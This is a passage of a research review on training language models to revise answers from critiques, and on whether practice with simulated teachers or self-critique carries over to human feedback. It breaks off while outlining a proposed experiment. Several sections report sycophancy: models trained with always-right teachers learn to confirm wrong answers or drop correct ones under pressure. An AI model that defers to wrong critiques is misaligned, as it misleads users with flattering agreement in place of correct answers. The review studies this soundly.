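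| Source of the instructions | Similarity to the worker's repair | Accuracy (DAE) | Accuracy (QAFactEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 0.835 | 2.248 |
| Crowd workers | 88.7 | 0.904 | 2.470 |
| Trained critic | 75.1 | 0.859 | 2.296 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 0.868 | 2.566 |
| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 0.860 | 2.604 |

The corrector could evidently use instructions from all three models, since both accuracy measures are higher than without instructions. It is unclear whether it used them as well as it used the workers' instructions. The similarity measure favours the workers, because the same person wrote the instruction and the repair used for comparison. The workers' instructions score highest on one accuracy measure, but GPT-4's score higher than the workers' on the other.

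The models' instructions were also less reliable. People judged 39% of the trained critic's instructions useful and another 31% partly useful. GPT-3.5 replied that no editing was needed in 23.9% of cases, although every summary contained an error. Even a corrector that followed such instructions perfectly would produce worse revisions, so the corrector's lower scores on one measure don't necessarily mean it had trouble with instructions from an unfamiliar author.

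*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, with more than 7,000 annotators. Some wrote critiques of chatbot answers, and others revised the answers to follow those critiques. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B learned to write critiques like the annotators', and another learned to revise. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the two copies together raised the original Llama model's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and that of Nemotron, a stronger Llama-based model, from 85.0 to 87.0.

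The critiques helped on hard requests. On Arena Hard, Nemotron scored 86.4 with the corrector that Wang and colleagues trained with critiques, and 84.5 with one trained on the same data without them. That difference is not large, since the margins of error are about 1.5 points either way. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the corrector without critiques did better, at 67.4 against 64.4.

In these tests, the corrector received machine-written critiques from a model that had learned to imitate the human ones. Wang and colleagues did not test it on critiques that Nemotron wrote without such training. They considered this impractical because those critiques were several times longer than the annotators' and too different from the corrector's training data. A corrector trained on self-critiques would face the reverse mismatch when it received human ones, but without the experiment, nobody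 knows how much such a mismatch would hurt performance.

Training on human critiques did not guarantee that the corrector would act on them either. After supervised fine-tuning, it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique named clear faults. Wang and colleagues stopped the copying with reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model to score revisions that followed the critique above both unchanged copies and revisions in which an annotator had ignored the critique and made other changes. Unlike a reward for correct answers, this reward depends on whether the revision follows the critique.

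### Self-generated critiques alone

None of these experiments trained a corrector only on its own critiques and then gave it human-written critiques. Two searches of preprints found no such study. One was for synthetic critiques in training combined with human-written feedback in testing, and the other was for simulated feedback that carries over to human feedback, in papers since June 2025. Neither covered websites, forums, news reports or research on code review, so such an experiment may exist.

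*MulFeRL* (2026) trains models over several turns with simulated verbal feedback and compares how different simulators affect the trained model. But all its tests give the model a single attempt and no feedback, so they don't show how it would respond to human feedback.

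## Does practice with a simulated teacher carry over to new tasks, new feedback styles and self-revision?

Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026 trained models to revise with help from a simulated teacher, then tested them on other tasks, with other teachers and with another style of feedback. Much of the improvement carried over. But the feedback always came from a model or from the task itself, so the results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to critiques from people.

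In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL2F). In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues call theirs social meta-learning, after the idea in psychology that children have to learn how to learn from other people. The second paper's five authors all worked on the first too, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

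### How the practice works

In both methods, the student practises on problems that a program can mark, and the dialogue ends when the student answers correctly or runs out of turns. The teacher must not give the answer away. The teacher can be a copy of the model in training, because its advantage is information the student lacks, not greater skill.

In social meta-learning, the student has up to four turns, and a later success earns a smaller reward. The student works through each problem in eight separate dialogues. If $r_k$ is the reward for dialogue $k$, the training program calculates

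$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the eight dialogues. It then makes the student's turns more likely in dialogues where $A_k$ is positive and less likely where it is negative. If all eight dialogues fail, the rewards are equal and the student learns nothing from that problem. This would happen often on hard problems if the student had only one attempt and no help. With a teacher's hints, a few dialogues may succeed, and the student can learn from the difference between these and the rest.

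Klissarov and colleagues checked whether teachers gave answers away. A program searched each comment for the correct answer, and a language model judged whether the comment revealed it. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. But a comment can contain much of the solution without stating the answer. In one dialogue about a differential equation, the teacher names the exact term the student has to cancel and the kind of correction that would cancel it.

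### New tasks with a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues trained three copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. One copy practised with a simulated teacher (RL2F), one was fine-tuned on solutions, and one was trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts. All three improved by similar amounts on their first attempts. When a teacher commented on their mistakes, only the RL2F copy's lead over the untrained model grew with each turn. Although it had practised only on mathematics, the RL2F copy also improved in later turns on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, while the copy trained on single attempts barely improved.

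These tests measure cumulative accuracy, the share of problems solved by a given turn. This share cannot fall as the student gets more attempts, and it can rise even if the student ignores the comments. The useful comparison is therefore between students with the same number of attempts.

In the larger experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash practised on a private set of harder mathematics problems. It then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate class, when both models had a teacher. With a teacher, it also improved on three kinds of task that were not in its training. Its score rose from 20.47 to 23.56 on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, from 33.33 to 37.03 on Codeforces programming problems, and from 42 to 56 on the language puzzles in Linguini. The average across the three rose from 31.93 to 38.86, while reinforcement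 learning on single attempts left it almost unchanged at 31.86.

Linguini accounts for two-thirds of this gain, and the other two improvements are only 3 to 4 points. The comparison gives no margins of error. It also gives only final scores, so some of the gain could come from better first answers. The Gemma experiments are more informative on this point because they report each turn separately.

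### New tasks without a teacher

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the trained Gemini model on ten multi-turn tasks that have no teacher. In some of these, the task itself gives feedback after each move. In Wordle, for example, the player learns from each guess which letters are right.

| Task | Before training | After single-attempt training | After RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |
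| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
| Only Connect wall | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
| Twenty questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |

The paper reports that RL2F raised the average score from 46.92 to 51.65. The ten scores in the table instead average 48.77 before training and 53.54 after, but the gain is about 4.7 or 4.8 points either way. About two-thirds of it comes from mazes and the Only Connect wall (a puzzle about sorting words into groups).

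The score on code editing fell by 2.66 points. This matters because editing a program is closer to a corrector's job than playing poker or solving a maze. Single-attempt training lowered the score by more than 9 points, so the cause may be the focus on mathematics rather than the practice with a teacher. Still, a model that gets better at using a teacher's comments can get slightly worse at editing code.

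These results suggest that the model learned something general about working over several turns, such as changing its approach when the first one fails, which would help in both Wordle and guided revision. However, these games are weak evidence about how well it would act on human critiques. Wordle's coloured squares always have the same meaning, but the model would have to work out what a person's sentence refers to.

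### In-context plasticity

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to "in-context plasticity", a model's ability to change its answer when new information appears in the conversation. The term comes from research on neural networks that gradually lose the ability to learn from new data. Here, the model changes its answers while its parameters stay fixed during the conversation.

The main example is a differential equation whose solution the model has to describe far from the origin. Both the trained and untrained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash first give the same wrong answer, $-1/(x-t)$. When the teacher questions the assumption behind it, the untrained model defends the answer and repeats it. After a second, more detailed comment, it repeats the answer again without any visible reasoning. The trained model tries a non-zero constant after the first comment and reaches the right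 answer after the second.

This qualitative finding is based on three pairs of example dialogues. Klissarov and colleagues call it a first clear sign that needs deeper investigation, and they do not report how often each model repeated itself across the whole test. The teacher's messages also differ within each pair, because the teacher responds to what each student writes. In one pair, the teacher tells the untrained model that several parts of its work are correct and that it should trust them. In another, the untrained model writes that two hints seem to contradict each other.

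A model could also look more plastic without better uptake of the comments, if it learned to try something different whenever an answer fails. That would have helped the models in *Feedback Friction* that kept returning to options they had already tried. A shuffled-feedback control could distinguish this habit from better use of the comments, but neither DeepMind paper reports one.

Cook and colleagues calculated the loss on the correct answer after each comment from the teacher. This loss is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on successful ten-turn dialogues, the loss fell as the conversation went on, while without this fine-tuning it showed no clear trend. Some of the fall could come from the model learning how successful dialogues usually end, however, and Cook and colleagues did not test for this by replacing the comments with irrelevant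 ones.

### Longer dialogues and different teachers

The social meta-learning experiments used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. The student practised in dialogues of up to four turns and was then tested on 500 new problems, with up to ten turns each. It kept improving after the fourth turn, so it had not just learned a four-step routine. Reinforcement learning worked much better than fine-tuning on successful dialogues, and lengthening the fine-tuning dialogues from four turns to ten made little difference.

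A student that practises over four turns also writes more answers during training, which could be an advantage. To test this, Cook and colleagues trained another student on single attempts but gave it 32 attempts at each problem instead of eight. The two students did about equally well on first attempts, but the lead of the one that had practised with a teacher grew as the dialogue continued. Extra practice at solving problems therefore does not explain the later gains. The student with dialogue practice may follow comments better, or it may only make better use of another attempt.

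The improvement carried over between mathematics and programming in both directions. The teacher's private information was the correct solution for mathematics problems and test results for programming problems. A student that practised with comments based on one kind of information could therefore use comments based on the other. After mathematics training, the student's first attempts at programming problems were about as good as the untrained model's, so most of its gain came in later turns. Cook and colleagues also ran the main comparisons with a second model, Qwen3-8B.

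They then varied the teacher. An untrained Gemma student solved more problems when stronger models commented on its work, presumably because those models explained its mistakes better. The choice of teacher mattered much less during training. When Gemma was the teacher in the test, students that had practised with stronger teachers did about as well as those that had practised with another copy of Gemma.

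This is a limited form of transfer between critics, since some students had to use comments from a model they had not trained with. Using a copy of the student as the teacher also makes training less expensive. But all the teachers were language models that had the same job and could see the answer, so switching between them is a smaller change than switching to a beginner who misdiagnoses the bug or a user who types half a sentence.

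### Problems revealed piece by piece

Cook and colleagues also tested a different style of feedback, using the Lost in Conversation benchmark. It splits a problem into pieces, and a simulated "lazy user" reveals one piece per turn. In a made-up example, the user asks how much paint a room needs, then gives its height, and only later mentions the two large windows. The later messages add to the request instead of identifying a mistake, so they are not critiques. The student had practised only on complete problems, with a teacher that corrected its errors.

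The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Training on Omni-MATH | Complete problem | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Practice with a teacher raised the score on problems given in pieces by 7.2 points, compared with 1 point for reinforcement learning on single attempts. The margins of error are 1 or 2 points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both kinds of reinforcement learning helped about equally on problems given whole, so better mathematics does not explain the difference. Cook and colleagues report a similar improvement on programming problems, again after training only on mathematics.

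This result is the closest to ordinary use in the two papers. But when the information came in pieces, the model still lost 24 points after training, compared with 29 before. The simulated user also never complained, changed its mind or gave a wrong detail.

Some of the gain may come from learning to wait, since a model that answers before it has all the information can stick to its early guess. Cook and colleagues strengthened this habit with Q-priming, an extra training stage before reinforcement learning in which the student learns to ask questions. To produce the training dialogues, they replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with questions, less often in later turns. The student's own model wrote these questions after seeing the teacher's private information, so the questions were useful.

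On Lost in Conversation, the resulting model made far fewer premature attempts and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question. This should help it find out what a user meant by an unclear critique. But asking for clarification is a different skill from understanding the critique, and a real user may not want to answer questions, while the simulated user was always there to provide the next piece of information.

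### Learning to predict the teacher's comments

Klissarov and colleagues also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments. At test time, this student worked without a teacher. It attempted a problem, commented on its own attempt as the teacher would have, and tried again.

To see why this could work, let $k$ be the teacher's private information, such as the correct answer. The teacher writes its comment $f$ after seeing $x$, $y_0$ and $k$, but the student has to predict it from $x$ and $y_0$ alone. Its best possible prediction is an average over what the private information might be:

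$$p(f \mid x, y_0) = \sum_k p(k \mid x, y_0)\, p(f \mid x, y_0, k).$$

To predict well, the student has to work out what the right answer might be and where the draft differs from it. This practice at finding errors should raise $q$, the chance that the model finds an error unaided. At test time, the student's critique still adds no evidence beyond the task and the draft, but during training the student has learned from comments by a teacher that knew the answers.

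The training substantially improved self-revision. The student did better with its own comments than a student did with the teacher's, although the teacher could see the answer. Klissarov and colleagues, who found this surprising, suggest that learning from an outside critic prevents the loops a model can fall into when its feedback to itself is biased. That could explain why self-revision improved, but not why it worked better than revision with the teacher's comments.

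Other explanations are possible. Predicting comments may have made the student better at mathematics in general. Its own comments may also have suited it better than the teacher's, some of which were confusing. And if the test counts a problem as solved once any attempt is right, as cumulative accuracy does, the student gets credit even if it would not have stopped at the right answer.

The student practised with outside feedback and got better at self-revision, which is the reverse of the transfer in question. It could improve this way because it had an informed critic to imitate. A model that trains on its own critiques has no such critic, so this result is weak evidence that self-critique would prepare a model for outside feedback.

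### Feedback only during training

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use critiques to improve a model's first answer. They argue that users want a good answer straight away and that usually no critique is available when the model needs one. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic was a Qwen3 model nearly thirty times as large. On mathematics and logic problems, the critic's instructions contained the problem and the attempt but no correct answer, so the critic was a stronger model rather than a simulated teacher with private information.

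They tried two methods. In self-distillation, the student revises its draft after reading the critique and then learns to produce the revision from the task alone. For a revision $y_i$, the training program uses the advantage

$$A_i = R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_{0,j}),$$

which is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the $N$ first attempts. Suppose that a quarter of the first attempts are right and that, thanks to the critiques, every revision is right. If the program compared the revisions only with one another, they would all look equally good and the student would learn nothing. Compared with the first attempts, each has an advantage of 0.75, so the student learns to write such answers without help.

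The second method, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the student to predict the critique. The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved on the first attempt, without feedback.

| Test | Before training | Single attempts | Two attempts with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
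| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The gains were large on the first three tests, which are reasoning puzzles, and smaller on mathematics. Both methods also improved creative writing, although a language model judged the results.

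Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts with critiques improved a model's second attempts. In most tests, though, its first attempts were about as good as those of a student trained without critiques. Binary Matrix was a large exception. So a model can get better at using feedback while improving little at the task when it has no feedback. A model could plausibly also get better at the task on its own without getting better at using feedback.

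Song and colleagues also tested how much the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a one-sentence verdict of right or wrong. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, students with full critiques generally did better on both attempts. The exception was the first attempt at Knights and Knaves under ordinary two-attempt training, where the kind of feedback made little difference. The self-distillation result is the clearest. First attempts had no feedback at test time, so the advantage must have come from training.

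Feedback modelling also helped with self-revision. Song and colleagues let the trained model critique and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. On mathematics, rewarding the model for useful self-critiques did not noticeably increase the gain from revising, but adding practice at predicting the larger model's critiques did. This improvement levelled off after a few rounds. Klissarov and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model and a critic that knew the answer, so the benefit of imitating a more capable or better-informed critic does not seem to depend on one set-up.

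### Who gave the feedback in these tests

In all these evaluations, the feedback came from a model, the task or the student itself, not from people. Cook and colleagues note that in the formal description of social meta-learning, the teacher's private knowledge could stand for what a human user knows. That covers the difference in knowledge between user and model, but not how human feedback differs from simulated feedback in wording and reliability. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this kind of training could encourage sycophancy, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones. Song and colleagues expect that feedback from real use would need filtering because it can be noisy or subjective.

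Two later papers also rely on simulated feedback. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses comments from a model acting as a judge, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses comments from judges or simulators to train models that imitate people. Both methods are designed to improve the answers a model gives without feedback, not its ability to revise with feedback.

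Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the problem they want to solve with a user who types "be concise" after a long explanation, a much simpler remark than any their teachers make. One commercial model shortens the explanation, while another replies that it will keep its replies short but doesn't revise the explanation. The words are clear, but the model has to infer that the user is asking for a revision. In the mathematics training, by contrast, comments always came after a wrong answer, and the student always had to try again.

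## Can training on one kind of feedback make a model worse with another?

Training a corrector on one kind of feedback could make it worse at using another. The corrector might get so used to one form of comment that it handles others badly, or, if the critic it trained with was unusually reliable, it might learn to accept comments even when they are wrong. The best-known evidence of the first problem comes from programming and is weaker than it looks. There is more reason to expect the second, although hardly anyone has measured it in trained correctors.

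### Nine combinations of feedback

Han and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems, with up to ten rounds of feedback on each. The feedback always included any compiler messages, and the researchers tested nine combinations of test results (from all, some or none of the tests) and comments (from an expert, a novice or neither). GPT-4o wrote both the expert and the novice comments, so none of the "human" feedback came from people.

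The models' ranking depended heavily on the combination of feedback. With expert comments and no test results, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct eventually solved 82.8% of the problems, about as many as GPT-4o (82.3%). With novice comments and full test results, it solved 48.2%, while GPT-4o solved 69.6%. More feedback sometimes led to worse results. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat solved 75.9% with expert comments alone but only 57.1% when full test results were added. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with complex feedback. A model can therefore do badly with a particular combination even if specialised training didn't cause the problem.

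Han and colleagues also conclude that training on one combination of feedback types can limit a model's ability to use others. They base this on a comparison of two sizes of the ReflectionCoder model with DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct models of the same sizes. To make the training data, *ReflectionCoder* (2024) had GPT-4 Code Interpreter write a program and some tests, run them, analyse any failure and try again. A fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder model then produced more of these sequences. The comments in the data are a model's analysis of its own failed tests, which is close to self-generated feedback. Han and colleagues match this training data to the combination of full test results and novice comments.

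The table gives the percentage of problems each model had solved by the end. The feedback included compiler messages in every row but the first.

| Feedback | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | ReflectionCoder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | ReflectionCoder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 35.2 | 37.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Full tests | 37.5 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 44.9 |
| Full tests, novice comments | 48.2 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
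| Expert comments | 82.8 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Some tests, expert comments | 82.5 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Full tests, expert comments | 83.1 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 84.2 |

ReflectionCoder leads on the familiar combination of tests and novice comments, and trails whenever an expert comments. But its lead is not good evidence that it learned to use familiar feedback. The smaller ReflectionCoder was 2.2 points ahead both on the first attempt and after ten rounds of tests and novice comments, because both small models gained exactly 13 points from that feedback. The larger ReflectionCoder leads by 0.6 points, or about seven problems.

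The deficit with expert comments is larger. The 33B versions of ReflectionCoder and DeepSeek-Coder solved the same number of problems on the first attempt, but with expert comments alone ReflectionCoder finished 4 points behind, or about 46 problems. This gap is probably not just noise. ReflectionCoder was about as quick as DeepSeek-Coder on the problems it did solve, and the two are within a point of each other on a score that gives most weight to early successes.

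### Did the training cause the deficit?

Han and colleagues write that ReflectionCoder started from DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct. If so, the deficit would mean that further training took away something the model could do before. *ReflectionCoder* suggests instead that its models and the Instruct models were fine-tuned separately from the same DeepSeek-Coder base. It lists them as alternative ways of fine-tuning that base, and contrasts the 300 million tokens its models trained on with 2 billion for Instruct. In that case, ReflectionCoder may never have had the skill it seems to have lost, and the deficit could come from its much smaller training set or from any other difference in the data.

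ReflectionCoder was also trained for another purpose, which was to write a correct program in one attempt. Its training gradually hides the sequence of failures and repairs, so that the model learns to produce the final code from the task alone. For a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model, adding these sequences to the training data raised the score on first attempts at HumanEval from 65.9% to 75.0%. A model built for first attempts is an odd choice for studying how well revision skills generalise, but Han and colleagues tested only existing models, and it may have been the only suitable one available.

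A second test in the same study weakens the conclusion further. In the live test, each model revises its own drafts, so the models face different errors and receive different comments. Han and colleagues also built a fixed version, in which every model revises the same drafts by CodeLlama-7B-Instruct and reads the same comments on them. In that version, ReflectionCoder scored lower than DeepSeek-Coder even on the combination it had trained for, by 1.3 points at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger. With expert comments, it trailed by 2.0 to 2.8 points at the smaller size and by 0.1 to 1.0 at the larger. The larger model therefore trailed most on the familiar kind of feedback, whereas an overspecialised model should trail most on unfamiliar kinds.

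Perhaps ReflectionCoder uses expert comments nearly as well as its sibling model but gets stuck on its own drafts more often. Either way, these scores can't show that training on one kind of feedback made the model worse at using another. The evidence of harm from template critiques in the database experiments is uncertain, but it comes from a better comparison because those correctors differed only in their training data.

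### What ordinary post-training did in 2023

This concern predates ConvCodeWorld. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on 586 problems in reasoning, programming and a text-based household simulator. A model had up to five turns, in which it could run Python code and propose at most two solutions. *MINT* measured how much the model's success rate rose when GPT-4 commented on its work.

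Many of the models came in two versions, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of the post-trained versions had instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on requests and good answers. Others also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer in comparisons. The table shows the gain from GPT-4's comments in percentage points. Vicuna is LLaMA-2 after instruction tuning on shared ChatGPT conversations, so its "before" figures are the same as LLaMA-2's.

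| Model | Post-training | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA 7B | Instruction tuning | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | Instruction tuning | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B | Instruction tuning | 14.5 | 10.2 |
| Lemur 70B | Instruction tuning | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | Instruction tuning | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | Instruction tuning | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | RLHF | 4.9 | 1.7 |
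| LLaMA-2 13B | RLHF | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | RLHF | 8.9 | 8.7 |

Models gained less from feedback after post-training in seven of the nine comparisons, and Wang and colleagues concluded that post-training generally hurt the ability to use feedback. Formatting errors explain some of the loss. The Vicuna models kept inserting a stray character that broke their code, which Wang and colleagues traced to the training conversations. The instruction-tuned CodeLLaMA 34B always wrapped its code in the wrong tag on programming tasks, where it gained 1.5 points, compared with 11.8 for the untuned version. It gained more than the untuned version on household tasks (30.6 points against 20.9) but less on reasoning, so formatting can't be the whole explanation. On tool use, Wang and colleagues caution that it is hard to conclude that RLHF hurts performance in general.

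Differences of this sort depend on how researchers set up the test. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on school mathematics when the prompt contained no worked examples. The tuned models caught up when examples were added. These models received no feedback, but the result suggests that a drop in performance after tuning does not always mean a model has lost an ability.

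Wang and colleagues are also among the few who checked simulated comments against human ones. Annotators rated 91.2% of GPT-4's comments at least as helpful as those written by people. After one turn of feedback, GPT-3.5, which had no special training as a corrector, solved 32.7% of the problems with human comments and 33.6% with GPT-4's. These similar results are encouraging for researchers who use simulated comments in tests, but they come from a single model and don't show how a model that has adapted to simulated comments through training would respond to human ones.

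### Does newer training still do this?

Newer models go through much more reinforcement learning, mostly on single attempts at problems with a known answer. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way often repeat themselves instead of adapting when they receive feedback. Training over several turns, with a message like "Let's try again" after each wrong answer, raised multi-turn accuracy by up to 14% without lowering accuracy on single attempts.

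*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-3B. The model trained over several turns did no better over eight turns than one trained on single attempts, and it did clearly worse when it had only one attempt. The model trained on single attempts also did about as well with eight independent attempts as it did over eight turns, so seeing its earlier mistakes hardly helped it.

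The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither supports a general rule that training on single attempts ruins a model's ability to use feedback. In the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, such training barely changed average performance with a teacher. The pattern in the 2023 models may therefore have come more from how developers tuned models at the time than from post-training itself.

### The reliability gap

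A simulated teacher that can see the correct answer is nearly always right when it flags an error, and in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* it gives feedback only after a wrong answer. A model trained to correct its answers with this feedback is never penalized for accepting the criticism. People also object to right answers, and how often they do so matters more as models improve.

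Suppose that a share $c$ of a model's answers are right, and that users object to right answers at rate $h$ and to wrong ones at rate $m$. The share of objections that are aimed at right answers is then

$$\frac{c\,h}{c\,h + (1-c)\,m}.$$

With the simulated teacher, $h$ is zero and so is the whole expression. Now take made-up users who object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 17% of their objections are mistaken. If it is right 90% of the time, 64% are, although the users are no worse at spotting errors than before. Giving in to every objection would be a tolerable habit in the first model and a bad one in the second. (This applies to matters of fact. When a user says that they wanted names and not addresses, the user is the authority and the corrector should give in.)

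Bad comments can considerably lower a model's success rate. Wang and colleagues had several models comment on GPT-3.5's work. GPT-4's comments raised its success rate by 15.2 points, but comments from the RLHF version of LLaMA-2 70B lowered it by 14.0 points, and comments from another version of GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.4. They don't report how much of these drops came from accepting false claims and how much from distraction.

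Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether practice with a teacher encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers want "plasticity" but fear sycophancy, and the two can look the same because in both cases the model drops its answer when someone objects. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the first answer was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) makes this distinction when it tests models from different stages of training. It measures regressive sycophancy, the rate at which a model abandons a right answer under pressure, and progressive sycophancy, the rate at which it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. A model that corrects itself well should have a low regressive rate and a high progressive rate.

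The closest evidence that training with reliable partners teaches a model to defer comes from an experiment that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adopts from Azarbal and colleagues (2025). A model trains on conversations in which users give the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The users are always right, and the model confirms their answers. After training, the model also confirms wrong answers. When every user is right, checking an answer and simply agreeing with it produce the same reply, so the training does not favor checking.

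The same logic applies to a corrector whose teacher is never wrong. But the users in these examples proposed answers rather than criticising a draft, and learning to agree with an answer is simpler than learning to carry out a mistaken repair. Researchers also chose the examples to produce sycophancy. If a teacher withholds the answer, the student has to work out the repair itself, and may notice while doing so that the teacher's claim is false.

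Being good at a task does not seem to be enough to protect a model from wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions with different kinds of justification, including a wrong solution written by another model. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these written justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best. A model trained to correct its answers using good feedback learns to rely on the same kind of detailed, plausible reasoning.

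Human feedback can also produce over-acceptance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that sycophancy often grows after training on people's preferences. It derives mathematically how bias in the people comparing answers can make the learned reward favour agreement over correctness. Replacing the simulated teacher with human raters would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

### Would mixed feedback prevent both harms?

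The obvious reply is that researchers could train on many forms of feedback and make some of the critiques deliberately wrong. A short calculation shows why wrong critiques might help. Let $a$ be the share of critiques that are right, and suppose that a corrector succeeds whenever it follows a right one. An obedient corrector then succeeds with probability $a$. Another corrector also follows right critiques but spots a wrong one with probability $d$, and then solves the problem by itself with probability $g$. It succeeds with probability

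$$a + (1-a)\,d\,g.$$

The second term is the reward for checking, and it is zero when the teacher is always right. With 30% wrong critiques, $d = 0.5$ and $g = 0.4$, it is 6 percentage points, which could be enough for reinforcement learning to teach the corrector to check. If the corrector can't tell wrong critiques from right ones, $d$ is zero and checking gains nothing. For the training to help with human critiques, the wrong critiques would therefore have to be detectable, at least with effort. They would also have to resemble the mistakes that people make, because a corrector that learns to reject absurd advice may still accept a beginner's plausible misdiagnosis.

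ReCrit and RefineRL already include part of this remedy. Both expose the corrector to criticism of correct work, which gives it an incentive to leave that work unchanged, but neither tests whether the corrector then judges human critiques better.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment on bad critiques in training. It used about 10,000 problems to make three training sets with the same drafts and target revisions but different critiques. The critiques identified the actual error in the first set, belonged to unrelated problems in the second, and were one fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect in the third. On GSM8K, the three models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%, but the untrained model had already scored 85.3%, so the test was too easy to separate them. The test also measured only whether answers were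 correct, so it would not reveal whether the models followed critiques. The second model could easily have learned to ignore critiques altogether, because it always saw irrelevant ones beside good revisions.

The evidence for varying the form of feedback is also mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues suggest that Vicuna 7B and Lemur escaped the general decline because they trained on real multi-turn conversations. Lemur's overall success rate did rise with tuning, which fits this explanation, but its gain from feedback still fell slightly. Vicuna 13B trained on the same sort of conversations and did badly. The database experiments with template critiques also suggest that a wider mixture is not necessarily better.

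A search found no studies that varied the share of wrong critiques in training and then measured how often the corrector followed wrong critiques.

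## What would a direct test of transfer look like, and why are there so few?

A direct test of transfer would train copies of one model on different kinds of critique and then give every copy the same human-written critiques. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately, and the calculations below suggest that a modest version would be affordable.

### Four copies of one model

The experiment starts with four copies of a base model. The first is not trained to correct drafts. The second trains on critiques it wrote itself, the third on critiques from a simulated teacher, and the fourth on human-written critiques. The three trained copies should get the same number of examples and amount of computation. Ideally they also get the same drafts and target revisions, so that only the critiques differ. Each of the four copies then revises the same set of new drafts three times, once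 with no feedback, once with a critique it writes itself, and once with a human-written critique.

The base model should write the test drafts. If each copy revised its own drafts, people would have to write new critiques for every copy, and some copies would have harder errors to fix than others.

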